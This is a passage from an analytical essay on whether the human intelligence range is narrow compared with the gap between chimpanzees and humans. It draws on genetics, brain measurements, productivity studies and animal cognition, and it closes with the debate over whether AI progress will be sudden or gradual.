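In this calculation, the spread between people is the same whether designing the next improvement to the brain would take an engineer a week or a thousand years. Grace noted that this might not hold if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of making a person slightly more intelligent by design. She also thought that people could draw stronger conclusions if they knew more about where the variation comes from. AI Impacts, the research project that published her argument, gave two examples. If people were rapidly becoming cleverer because of new brain architecture, that would suggest such improvements are easy to find. If people became much cleverer when their brains used more energy for thinking, that would suggest simply scaling up a mind brings large gains.

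Yudkowsky's exception for knockouts looks harder to apply if everyone carries some damage, because then there is no clear line between a broken brain and an intact but dull one. Readers of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* raised this problem too. One mentioned that perhaps 2% of people can't recognize faces, which had gone unnoticed because they work around it and don't talk about it. Another suggested that the mind has so many minor mechanisms that most people may be missing several.

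Scott Alexander complained on Slate Star Codex that mutational load leaves too much unexplained. He wrote that it may account for differences between people, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. The complaint is right, although Grace was answering a different question. Her explanation of why people should differ in intelligence doesn't include an estimate of how much they differ, so it can't be used to compare the human range with the distance to a mouse.

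Alexander suggested a way to combine the two ideas. If the human design is far above that of any other animal, damage can greatly lower a person's intelligence and still leave them well above a chimp. In the same way, faults can leave a rocket car with a top speed anywhere from zero to 300 miles per hour, but can slow an ox cart by only a few miles per hour. On this view, the human range is wide because the gap between humans and other animals is so large. Alexander thought this fitted the evidence well but found it shocking. The explanation depends on how far above other animals people are.

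### What genes contribute to test scores

Genetic studies can test how much of the difference between people Grace's broken parts explain. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest search so far for common genetic variants associated with intelligence scores. Most of the data came from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers that included a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. About 38% of the participants of European ancestry had never taken the test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other facts about them. Adding results from an earlier group of studies brought the total to 490,700 people.

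They found 620 separate places in the genome where a common variant was reliably associated with scores. More places than this matter, because the count kept rising as the sample grew. The first round of UK Biobank tests, with 146,467 people, had yielded 92 places, and a sample of 283,418 people with measured scores had yielded 390. A common variant typically changes a score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation (1.5 IQ points).

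Rare variants can have much larger effects. van den Berg and colleagues identified 26 genes in which rare damaging variants were associated with scores. In seven such genes from earlier work, the variants had effects of roughly a quarter to one standard deviation, or about 4 to 15 IQ points. People who carried more rare damaging variants also tended to score lower, as the mutational load hypothesis predicts. The study's use of estimated scores is a weakness, because they probably partly reflect income and education as well as reasoning ability.

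The share of all variation that comes from rare harmful variants is much less certain. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. Studies of twins and siblings put it at about 0.6 to 0.8 for general intelligence, but common variants accounted for only 0.16 to 0.23 in the UK Biobank analyses. If rare variants accounted for all the remaining heritability, they would explain roughly 40 to 60% of the differences in scores.

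That is almost certainly too high. Scores on the UK Biobank test correlate at only about 0.6 from one sitting to the next, and this noise lowers the estimate for common variants. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, reported that a method which uses families as well as unrelated people recovers the missing heritability. They thought the usual DNA methods miss it mainly because those methods detect less common variants poorly. But they warned that the recovered figure may include effects of the home, because parents' genes influence how they raise their children.

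Height offers a loose comparison. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* attributed 11.2% of the heritability of height to variants with a frequency below 1%. If test scores were similar, rare damaging variants would explain only a modest part of the differences between most people. They could still matter a great deal near the bottom of the range, where a single variant can lower a score by 15 points. People with severe impairments are also presumably less likely to volunteer for a study like UK Biobank.

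The biologist Gerald Crabtree has argued that harmful mutations are no longer in balance and that human intellect is declining as they accumulate. Kalinka, Kelava and Lewitus disputed this in *Our robust intellect* (2013). Grace's argument depends only on a steady supply of mutations, not on a decline in intellect.

The genetic findings suggest that broken fuel tanks explain only part of the variation. Much of it looks more like thousands of tiny differences in tuning, some of them perhaps harmful and others neutral, or useful in one way and harmful in another. Because these are small adjustments, they support the second step of the original argument, but they don't support the third. Tuning makes a rocket car faster, but knowing how to tune one is of little use to someone who hasn't built it yet. Small adjustments can also add up, which is why the physicist Stephen Hsu thinks that genetic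 engineering could make people far more intelligent than anyone who has lived.

### Brain volume

People with larger brains do score higher on average, but the relationship is weak. Deary and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general intelligence in 18,426 people, which means the two measures share less than 8% of their variation. Someone whose brain was two standard deviations larger than average (larger than about 98% of people's) would be expected to score only about 8 IQ points above the mean.

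Earlier estimates of the correlation vary. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports that the estimate fell from 0.33 to 0.24 when a later review pooled 88 studies, partly because journals had preferred to publish strong positive results. The choice of test also matters. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports that two analyses of earlier UK Biobank data, which used only the short reasoning test, found correlations of 0.177 and 0.19, the second in 13,608 people. A noisy test lowers the measured correlation, so the higher figure from a fuller set of tests is probably more accurate.

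Even then, the correlation doesn't establish that extra volume causes higher scores. Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out that good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could affect both, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. His example of the very top of the human range was the mathematician John von Neumann. He observed that von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size to do far more than twice the average person's science.

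Yudkowsky concluded that something other than size can produce large gains in scientific work. That fits his view of brain design, but if brains of similar size can differ so much in what they achieve, their physical similarity is poor evidence that they are close in ability. Slate Star Codex similarly argued that most harmful mutations probably make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, so differences in volume would understate differences in intelligence.

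### Einstein's brain

Researchers have also examined Einstein's own brain for differences. The pathologist Thomas Harvey kept it after the 1955 autopsy and gave pieces to about a dozen investigators over the following decades. *Different brain structures associated with artistic and scientific creativity* summarizes the main results. It reports that Marian Diamond's group counted more nerve cells and glial cells, which support nerve cells, than in ordinary brains. Anderson and Harvey found that the brain weighed less than the average man's and that its cortex was thinner in one frontal area, with the nerve cells packed more densely. Sandra Witelson's group reported that the parietal cortex, which helps with spatial reasoning, was 15% wider than in their comparison group.

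The anthropologist Dean Falk later studied photographs of Einstein's whole brain. The introduction to an interview with her in Scientific American, *The Secrets of Einstein's Brain*, presents his cortex as dramatically different from that of a person of average intelligence. Falk was more careful in the interview itself. She said that her team had compared the brain with published descriptions of 85 normal ones, and that at times they could make "reasoned speculations" about his gifts.

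All of these results are hard to interpret because they come from a single brain. If Einstein's brain were an ordinary one picked at random, it would have about a 1 in 43 chance of having the highest or lowest value among 86 brains on any given measurement. An investigator who looked at 43 features could expect to find one such extreme by luck, and having more investigators makes chance findings more likely. According to the DNA Learning Center's *Einstein's Brain*, Harvey thought that only the work with Diamond and Witelson had brought science any closer to an explanation, so the famous findings are a selection from a larger number of attempts.

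Cause and effect are also uncertain, and a psychology textbook from Macmillan raises the possibility that a lifetime of mathematics changed Einstein's parietal lobes. The brains of other eminent people don't show a clear pattern either. Collectors in Europe and Russia began preserving the brains of eminent scientists and artists in the 1830s, but *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* reports that early attempts to find the source of their talent revealed little.

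Even if all the reported differences are real and were there from birth, most are in the size, folding and cell counts of regions that everyone has. The nearest thing to a difference in design is Witelson's finding that Einstein lacked the parietal operculum, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain that other people have.

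## How far apart are people when ability is measured in absolute units?

Brains that look alike can perform very differently, so estimating the human range requires measuring performance. IQ can't measure the range in absolute units because its scale has no zero point. Among eight billion people, the highest scorer should be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of 196. If test makers had set the average at 1,000 and kept the same spread, that person would score 1,096, which is less than 10% above average rather than nearly double it. Differences between scores may also mislead. *IQ reference chart*, a web page on IQ scores, quotes an author who doubted that ten points stand for the same amount of intelligence everywhere on the scale.

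Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, where zero means none of the thing being measured. Digits recalled, minutes taken and papers published all have a true zero. Someone who recalls eight digits has recalled twice as many as someone who recalls four, regardless of how the test is scored.

### Wechsler's ratios

David Wechsler, the American psychologist who created the best-known adult IQ tests, collected measurements of this kind in a 1935 book, *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to William Stephenson's review, Wechsler used about ninety studies, with samples ranging from around 200 people to 96,239 American soldiers. For each trait, he compared the 2nd and 999th person in every thousand by dividing the larger measurement by the smaller. He left out the first and last person because errors and freak values tend to occur at the extremes.

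| Measurement | Ratio of 999th to 2nd person |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

The ratios are small and tend to rise with the complexity of the ability. The ratios for body temperature and IQ don't belong in the table. Ordinary thermometer scales have no true zero, and on the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the ratio for body temperature would be under 1.01. IQ has the problem described above, though testers in 1935 usually computed a child's IQ by dividing mental age by actual age, so the figure wasn't completely arbitrary.

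Wechsler was also too fond of neat numbers. He had earlier suggested that people differ at most by a factor of 2.718, the base of natural logarithms, but his own figure for hard learning exceeds that. In the book he found that the ratios clustered at powers of 1.26. Stephenson wondered whether this was another unconscious search for perfection.

Digit span fits Wechsler's pattern. Most adults can repeat between five and nine digits after hearing them once, a ratio of 1.8. Vocabulary also has a true zero, but the ratio can depend heavily on which words the tester counts. Suppose one adult knows 50,000 words and another knows 25,000, a ratio of two to one. If both know the 20,000 most common words and the tester counts only rarer ones, the totals become 30,000 and 5,000, a ratio of six to one.

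Hard exams are an extreme case. AI Impacts noted that in one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100, so the ratio between their scores is undefined. The entrants who scored zero could presumably do a good deal of mathematics, but earning even one mark on the Putnam requires much more than that.

Stephenson made a similar objection. University College London gave an intelligence test to about 400 applicants a year, and he put the scores at 50 and 400 for Wechsler's two extremes, a ratio of eight to one. He thought the ratio would rise into the hundreds if a wide enough range of people were tested. Candidates had limited time for each question, and he expected a test with more questions to increase the ratio further. But if everyone worked at a steady rate, doubling the length would double both scores and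 leave the ratio at eight. It would grow only if the weaker candidates could seldom finish the extra questions.

Wechsler thought of a mental capacity as something like a volume, such as the amount of air a person's lungs can hold. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Turkheimer disagrees with treating intelligence this way. Lungs hold the same number of litres whatever the doctor asks the patient to do, but intelligence has no agreed unit. I therefore trust Wechsler's ratios as evidence about card sorting and memory, but much less as evidence about intelligence in general.

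Wechsler's cut-off at one in a thousand also leaves out anyone as rare as Einstein. This matters little if ability follows a bell curve. With a ratio of 2.5 between the extremes, the best person in a thousand would be about 43% above average, and the best in 3.5 million about 71% above. But Wechsler found that hardly any of his data followed a bell curve, and the distribution of scientists' output is far from bell-shaped.

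### Output at work

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, published a study of how much individual researchers produce. The top people in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as those at the bottom, who were also the most numerous. Shockley later promoted eugenics, and a blog essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, traces the roots of those views to this paper, but the gap in output doesn't depend on his views.

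Differences in most jobs are smaller. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) compared the spread of workers' output across occupations, after correcting for measurement error and for employers' earlier screening of the workers. The standard deviation was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex. It was considerably larger still in sales. At these figures, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one standard deviation below it in simple jobs, and about 2.8 times as much in the most complex jobs.

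A recent estimate for academic scientists is far higher. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated productivity from a survey of professors at about 150 American institutions rather than from paper counts. They asked how much salary each professor would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of funding. Someone who would pay much more presumably expects to get more science out of it. The team converted the answers into productivity estimates using a model of how researchers use time and money.

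Within a major field, a researcher at the 90th percentile was estimated to be about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, and after controlling for other differences, the ratio was about 29. Bertolotti and colleagues treat these figures as plausible upper bounds because they are based on professors' beliefs about themselves and on hypothetical choices, though the estimates correlate with publications, citations and grants.

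In management research, Aguinis (2015) calls people at the top of such distributions "productivity stars" and studies what makes them more or less common. In the textbook extreme, a fifth of the workers produce four fifths of the output, which makes them on average 16 times as productive as the rest.

### The 28 to 1 programmer

Output is easier to compare when everyone does the same task. The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which tested whether programmers debug faster when they use a computer directly or when they hand in each run and wait two hours for the result. Twelve programmers, with seven years' experience on average, each wrote and debugged one program that evaluated algebraic equations and another that found the way through a maze. The slowest took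 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the maze program, the slowest took 26 hours and the fastest took 1.

Dickey (1981), in *Programmer Variability*, went back to the original data and found that the slower of the two programmers behind the famous ratio had worked in machine language with the two-hour waits, while the faster one had used a high-level language and had direct access to the computer. After allowing for such differences, and for how well people already knew the system, Dickey attributed a ratio of only about 5 to 1 to differences between the programmers themselves.

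*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) makes a milder correction. Separating the two working conditions brings the largest ratio down to 14 to 1, and leaving out the people who used low-level code brings it to 9.5 to 1. Prechelt's more important objection is to comparing the fastest person with the slowest at all, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower, which raises the ratio.

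He assembled results from 614 people working on 61 tasks and compared typical members of the slow and fast groups instead. The middle person in the slowest quarter usually took two to three times as long as the middle person in the fastest quarter. The same ratio for the slower and faster halves was about two. These figures are rough too, because many of the participants were students and, in most of the experiments, some people saved time by handing in worse work.

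To account for differences in quality, Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* uses data from developers who had to fix inadequate solutions before a task counted as finished. Across four data sets and 21 tasks, the top half of developers were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half. The paper also describes a study of almost 200 programmers at one company over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as the rest, though not everyone worked on the system full time.

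Individuals can differ tenfold even when the top and bottom halves of a group differ only about twofold. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, McConnell calls a tenfold difference between programmers with the same experience one of the most replicated results in the field. Bertolotti and colleagues still cite the 28 to 1 study as a precedent for the very large differences they found among scientists, though it is weaker support than it appears.

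### How small advantages multiply

According to Stephenson, Wechsler thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight advantage leads to vast differences in output. His small ratios could therefore be consistent with large differences in achievement. Shockley's paper offered a mechanism for how a slight advantage could have such a large effect.

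To publish useful research, a scientist has to have an idea, read up on it, run experiments, write a paper and get it into a journal. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on processes of this kind, points out that each step uses the product of the one before. A brilliant idea has little effect if its owner can't be bothered to write it down. Shockley therefore multiplied the factors:

output = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*₈

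If the eight steps multiply, someone who is 50% better than average at all of them produces about 25.6 times as much as an average colleague (1.5⁸). If the steps were added, the same person would produce only 50% more. With multiplication, a 10% advantage at every step slightly more than doubles output (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

The model also explains why output is so lopsided. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and that sum tends toward a bell curve when there are many independent factors. Output then follows a log-normal distribution, with most people bunched at the low end and a long tail of very productive ones. Jørgensen found that this distribution was among those that best fitted his programmers.

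Wechsler's ratios could produce the gaps that others have measured if the eight factors multiply together. Suppose that each factor is log-normal, and that the best and worst people in a thousand differ on it by 2.5 to 1, as they do at card sorting. If skill at one step is unrelated to skill at another, strengths and weaknesses partly cancel, and the ratio for total output is 2.5 raised to the square root of 8, or about 13 to 1. If the same people are best at everything, the ratio is 2.5⁸, or about 1,500 to 1. Real people are somewhere in between, because *g* ties many mental skills together.

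The version with unrelated skills predicts a ratio of about 2.7 between the middle of the fastest quarter of programmers and the middle of the slowest, which fits Prechelt's finding of two to three. For the scientists, it predicts about 3 to 1 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which is far too low. Even if the same people were best at everything, the ratio would be about 23, still short of Bertolotti and colleagues' lower figure of 29. Research may have more than eight steps, people may differ more at each step than they do at sorting cards, or something other than skill may explain part of the gap.

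This shows that a large gap in output is poor evidence of an equally large gap in the abilities behind it. Einstein accomplished far more than his colleagues, but he could have been close to them in each separate ability. It doesn't prove that Shockley's account is right, since other processes can also produce a long tail.

### Training, motivation and opportunity

Schooling accounts for some of the largest gaps between people. A thousand years ago, the typical person couldn't read or do written arithmetic, but in much of the world the typical person now can. Nobody would attribute this to a change in brains. If a test compares people who have studied a subject with people who haven't, the ratio of their scores mostly measures the effect of studying.

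Among people who already do a job, extra years of experience seem to matter less. Jørgensen found that the difference between more and less productive developers stayed constant as they gained experience. *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality* mentions reported cases in which experience did not improve professionals' performance or even made it worse. About 30% of the variation in Jørgensen's data came from individual developers working faster on some tasks than on others. A single timed task therefore exaggerates the lasting difference between two people.

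Motivation can be added to Shockley's model as another factor in the product. Working 50% harder then raises a researcher's output as much as being 50% better at any single step. Opportunity may matter even more in science. Bertolotti and colleagues attributed only about half of the variation in scientists' output to differences in productivity, and the rest to factors such as funding and time. Their measure of productivity also couldn't separate ability from advantages built up over a career. A well-known professor with a good laboratory and good students will get more from an extra dollar than an equally able professor without those advantages.

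These are all reasons to think that output exaggerates differences in ability. Selection has the opposite effect. Nearly everyone in the studies of scientists and programmers was able enough to get into the field, so the samples leave out most of the lower part of the human range.

### Are most people closer to beginners than to the best?

A critic of Yudkowsky's drawing has argued that for many mental tasks, the median practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world. The critic also suggested that the median person can't do some tasks at all, such as inventing general relativity before 1920 or solving the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and so on those tasks is closer to a chimpanzee, or even a rock, than to the best in the world.

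The examples are circular. Only people at the very top could be expected to manage these feats, so most people would fail at them however narrow the human range was. If everyone's highest jump were between 2.00 and 2.01 metres, nearly everybody would fail to clear a bar at 2.009 metres, but the failure rate would not show how much people differ.

The critic accepted this and moved from single feats to whole fields, such as research in pure mathematics. In that field, the least able people can contribute nothing, the median person could contribute a little at best, and the leading mathematicians contribute a great deal. This comparison is better, but it has the same problem as the Putnam. Counting new theorems only measures very advanced work, and most of the people who score zero have never had the training.

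The claim about median practitioners is stronger, because it compares people who have at least learned the task. Whether it is true depends on whether we compare people by subtraction or division. Suppose a beginner produces nothing, the median practitioner produces 1 unit and the best in the world produces 25. By subtraction, the median is 1 unit from the beginner and 24 from the best. By division, the best is 25 times as productive as the median, but no multiple of the beginner's output equals the median's. The critic put the gap between the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and the median person at 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a dull one. But chess ratings have no true zero either, so they can't provide the absolute unit this comparison needs.

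Measuring how quickly people learn an unfamiliar task would remove much of the effect of earlier training. Psychologists have also run this kind of test on monkeys and apes.

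## How far are people from other animals?

The narrow-band claim is true only if *A*, the distance from a chimpanzee to the weakest ordinary person, is large compared with *H*, the human range. Almost everyone agrees that people are more intelligent than chimpanzees, but it is hard to find a test that suits both well enough to measure the difference.

### Picking the odd one out

The oddity problem is one candidate for comparing people with other animals. An experimenter shows three objects, two of them alike, and rewards the subject for choosing the third. The experimenter doesn't explain the rule, but counts how many trials each subject needs to find it. People debating Yudkowsky's drawing have cited figures from one such experiment. Monkeys needed about 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The gap between the children and the best humans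 (622 trials) is slightly larger than the gap between the chimpanzees and the children (550). It is much larger as a ratio, since the children needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best humans, while the chimpanzees needed 1.7 times as many as the children.

The figures appear to come from a 1968 study by Strong, Drash and Hedges, and its design makes them hard to use. Thomas and Frost (1983), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys*, explain that the study used a harder version of the problem, in which the two matching objects are not identical. Two might be red and the third blue, while all three differ in shape and size. On the next trial, the matching property might be shape. Subjects had to choose correctly 90% of the time in two consecutive sessions of 30 trials, and only those with earlier experience of oddity problems managed it, so the counts don't compare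 beginners. Even someone who saw the rule at once would also need 60 trials to pass. If the counts include those 60 trials, removing them makes the best humans nine times as fast as the children.

An easier pass mark changes the numbers a lot. In *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans*, Noble and Thomas (1985) gave ten college students problems of the same type and required only nine correct answers in ten successive trials. The median was 23.5 trials, but three of the ten students failed to pass within the 65 trials allowed. Bernstein's 1961 experiment also had an easier pass mark than the 1968 study, and in it apes took between 530 and 640 trials and monkeys between 940 and 2,060. Those apes needed fewer trials than the children in the 1968 study, which is a good reason not to compare counts across experiments.

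Even within one experiment, a count of trials reflects more than intelligence. Thomas (1980) pointed out in *Evolution of Intelligence* that one species may do worse than another because of its eyesight, its hands or its interest in the reward. Squirrel monkeys, for example, have poorer colour vision than most people. Noble and Thomas thought this might explain why the monkeys found one colour-dependent task easier than another, while students found the reverse.

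Thomas preferred to ask whether a species could learn a given kind of task at all. He arranged the kinds of learning in eight levels, from getting used to a repeated stimulus up to grasping logical relations between concepts. Oddity, when properly tested, belongs at the sixth level. In *Comparative studies in simple oddity learning*, Strong and Hedges (1966) gave the simpler problem to several species. Rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees learned it, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. But the experiment used only nine objects, so the same object could be right on one trial and wrong on another, and Thomas and Frost suspected that this had confused the animals. Pigeons later learned the concept in a better-controlled experiment. Thomas's levels rank minds but don't give the distances between them that are needed for *H*/*A*.

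### The same tests for apes and toddlers

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports a much larger comparison, of 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each subject spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some tasks were about the physical world and included following a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger and using a stick to reach something. The others were social and included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and pointing to a hidden reward.

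The researchers wanted to know whether people simply have more general intelligence than apes or are specially equipped to learn from one another. The children should have led on both the physical and the social tasks if the first explanation was right, and mainly on the social tasks if the second was. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of trials right, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes between 33% and 36%.

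Chimpanzees and children scored differently on some of the physical tasks. Chimpanzees did better at following a reward as it changed places, adding quantities and using the stick, while children did better when they had to work out a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues warned against reading much into the percentages themselves, since on some tasks a subject could get a third or a half of the trials right by guessing.

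The result is often useful against the idea that humans are better at everything from birth, but it can't supply *A*. The children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Any lead adult humans have on physical problems must mostly appear after the age of two and a half, as the brain grows and other people teach the child. The case against general intelligence is also weaker than it looks, because a child who has caught up with a ten-year-old chimpanzee in a quarter of the time may well be a faster learner in general.

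The tests may also be too coarse to pick up some differences in intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. But Robert Deaner's team at Duke University found that great apes consistently beat monkeys and lemurs on various other tests, according to *Apes, not Monkeys, Ace IQ Tests* (2006). If both findings about monkeys are right, the 16 tasks miss some of the difference between apes and monkeys, and they may also miss some of the difference between apes and people.

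The social gap may be too large for a different reason, because every subject had a human tester, which presumably suited the children better. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where somebody wrongly thought an object was, even though the chimpanzees knew it had gone. Researchers once thought that only humans could follow a false belief. Abstraction seems to be another difference of degree. Felsche, Völter and colleagues (2024) found in *How can I find what I want?* that children picked up abstract patterns, chimpanzees did so to a lesser extent, and capuchin monkeys gave no conclusive sign of it.

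### The chimpanzee who beat the students

A young chimpanzee called Ayumu outperformed university students on a famous memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, tested three chimpanzee mothers and their offspring. Digits appeared on a touch screen and then turned into white squares, which the subject had to touch in the numerical order of the digits they replaced. Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reports that Ayumu and the students both succeeded about 80% of the time when the digits stayed visible for about two thirds of a second. When the digits were visible for only 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

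But Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not practised at all. Other researchers later trained two people on the task, and their accuracy matched his. In another experiment, two university students did substantially better than Ayumu after enough practice. These are tiny samples, but even one trained person matching Ayumu is enough to show that the original gap wasn't due to a limit of human memory.

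The same task provides rare evidence of how much chimpanzees differ from one another. Ayumu's mother, Ai, was the first chimpanzee to learn Arabic numerals, and Discover reports that she did worse than both her son and the students. Yudkowsky's line has a single point for the chimpanzee, but on this test untrained students would fall between Ai and Ayumu.

### Neurons and brain volume

Physical measurements avoid the problem of finding a fair test. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. Her figures are about 71 million neurons for a mouse and 86 billion for a person, with an estimate of 28 billion for a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee therefore has about 400 times as many neurons as a mouse, while a person has only about 3 times as many as a chimpanzee. But the difference in number between chimpanzee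 and person is about twice the difference between mouse and chimpanzee. Encephalization quotients show the same reversal. Neuron counts aren't a scale of intelligence, since an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, nearly all of them in the cerebellum.

Brain volume at least allows a comparison within our species. In a sample of 46 men that Scott Alexander cited on Slate Star Codex, volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees' run from 275 to 500. Alexander thought the range among the men was about as large as the gap between the smallest of their brains and a chimpanzee's. That is roughly true for a chimpanzee with a very large brain, since the men's range is 450 cubic centimetres and the gap is 550. For a chimpanzee in the middle of its species' range, the gap is about 660, and *H*/*A* is 0.7. The men's largest brain is 1.4 times the size of their smallest,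 which is 2.7 times the size of that mid-range chimpanzee's.

Alexander called this a very weak proxy, and it is weaker than he allowed. Brain volume is only weakly related to intelligence, so the largest of the 46 brains may not have belonged to the cleverest man. The range of 450 cubic centimetres is a difference in brain size, and we can't assume that the village idiot would be at one end of it and Einstein at the other.

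### Whales and the zoological IQ

Alexander gave a bolder reason to think the human range might be wide. On the Zoological IQ scale he invented, people score so far above other animals that there is room for very large differences among people.

He suggested that humans might be to brainpower what whales are to size. Most of the variation in animal size is among whales, and he wrote that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. Once animals had a place where enormous bodies were useful, and a way to grow them, evolution went from a land animal to whales within a few million years.

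The analogy works only if weights are compared by subtraction. By ratio, an elephant weighs more than a billion billion times as much as a bacterium, while one blue whale weighs at most a few times as much as another. Alexander's proposal is still useful because it shows that a very large gap between chimpanzees and people doesn't by itself make the human range narrow.

### What culture does to the drawing

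Nobody could build a rocket or make a good winter coat without methods that other people worked out, but all these comparisons treat intelligence as a property of individuals. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its dominance mainly to this accumulated knowledge, and much less to individuals' ability to solve problems. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people fed themselves. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but they didn't follow all the steps that made it safe.

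Herrmann and colleagues similarly think that a child's early social skills give access to everything else, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

If this is right, the chimpanzee's position on the line depends on whether people are measured with their culture or without it. Suppose that without culture a chimpanzee scores 10, the village idiot 20 and Einstein 40. The human range is then twice the distance from chimpanzee to idiot. If culture adds 100 points to each man's score, the two men score 120 and 140, *H*/*A* falls to 0.18, and the result looks like Yudkowsky's drawing. But if culture multiplies each man's score by five, they score 100 and 200, and the human range is still slightly wider than the distance from chimpanzee to idiot.

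Both possibilities are partly right. Language, cooking and money help nearly everyone, which is more like addition. Mathematics is more like multiplication, because a brilliant person can do far more with a textbook than a dull person can.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. The apes in the 2007 study had grown up in close contact with human caretakers, and they still lagged far behind toddlers on the social tasks. Something in a human brain lets a child take in what others know. This ability might come from a fairly small change in brain design, which could then produce the huge difference in accomplishment.

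Cultural learning may also make individuals cleverer over evolutionary time. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both live under similar conditions, the Sumatrans solved problems better. Two species are too few to rule out other causes, such as a different diet in the past, but the result fits the idea that species with more to learn from others evolve better brains. If so, Henrich's two ingredients would be hard to separate.

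### Was evolution trying to build an engineer?

If *A* is enormous, and evolution crossed it quickly with a brain only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, that seems like a warning about AI, because a modest change in design might turn a machine of little use into one that can run a civilization. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected a gradual takeoff, answered this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*.

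Christiano argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for living as chimpanzees, which takes skills that overlap only a little with those that let people take over the planet, such as technology, science and the ability to build up a culture. Simple changes that would have made a chimpanzee much better at technology could therefore lie unused for millions of years. Once those skills became more useful, evolution could make the changes quickly. AI developers, by contrast, want useful machines from the start and will look for each improvement as soon as they can. Christiano therefore thought progress in AI's usefulness would be much smoother than the step from chimpanzee to human.

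He added that people outperform chimpanzees by much less at things chimpanzees evolved to do. The 2007 tests fit this to some extent, since they involved tracking food, comparing amounts and using sticks, all of which chimpanzees ordinarily do. However, the humans tested were toddlers.

One reply is that developers don't select directly for usefulness either. They train a language model largely to predict text, and useful abilities emerge from that training, sometimes unexpectedly. Developers could therefore neglect a crucial ability, as evolution neglected technological ability in chimpanzees. Christiano had partly anticipated this reply. He accepted that a single training run can produce sudden changes, but denied that the whole field would overlook something valuable as evolution did. The strength of his argument depends on how good researchers are at noticing what their systems lack.

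Another reply is that the step was small. Even if evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, it produced the missing pieces without foresight and without making brains hundreds of times larger. In 2013, Yudkowsky similarly used the history of our ancestors as evidence that putting more resources into brains can bring large gains. If Christiano is right, that history is still evidence, but of how easy the improvements were after a long period without selection for them. Engineers who had been looking for such improvements all along might already have used up the easy ones.

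## Why would a narrow human range make AI progress look sudden?

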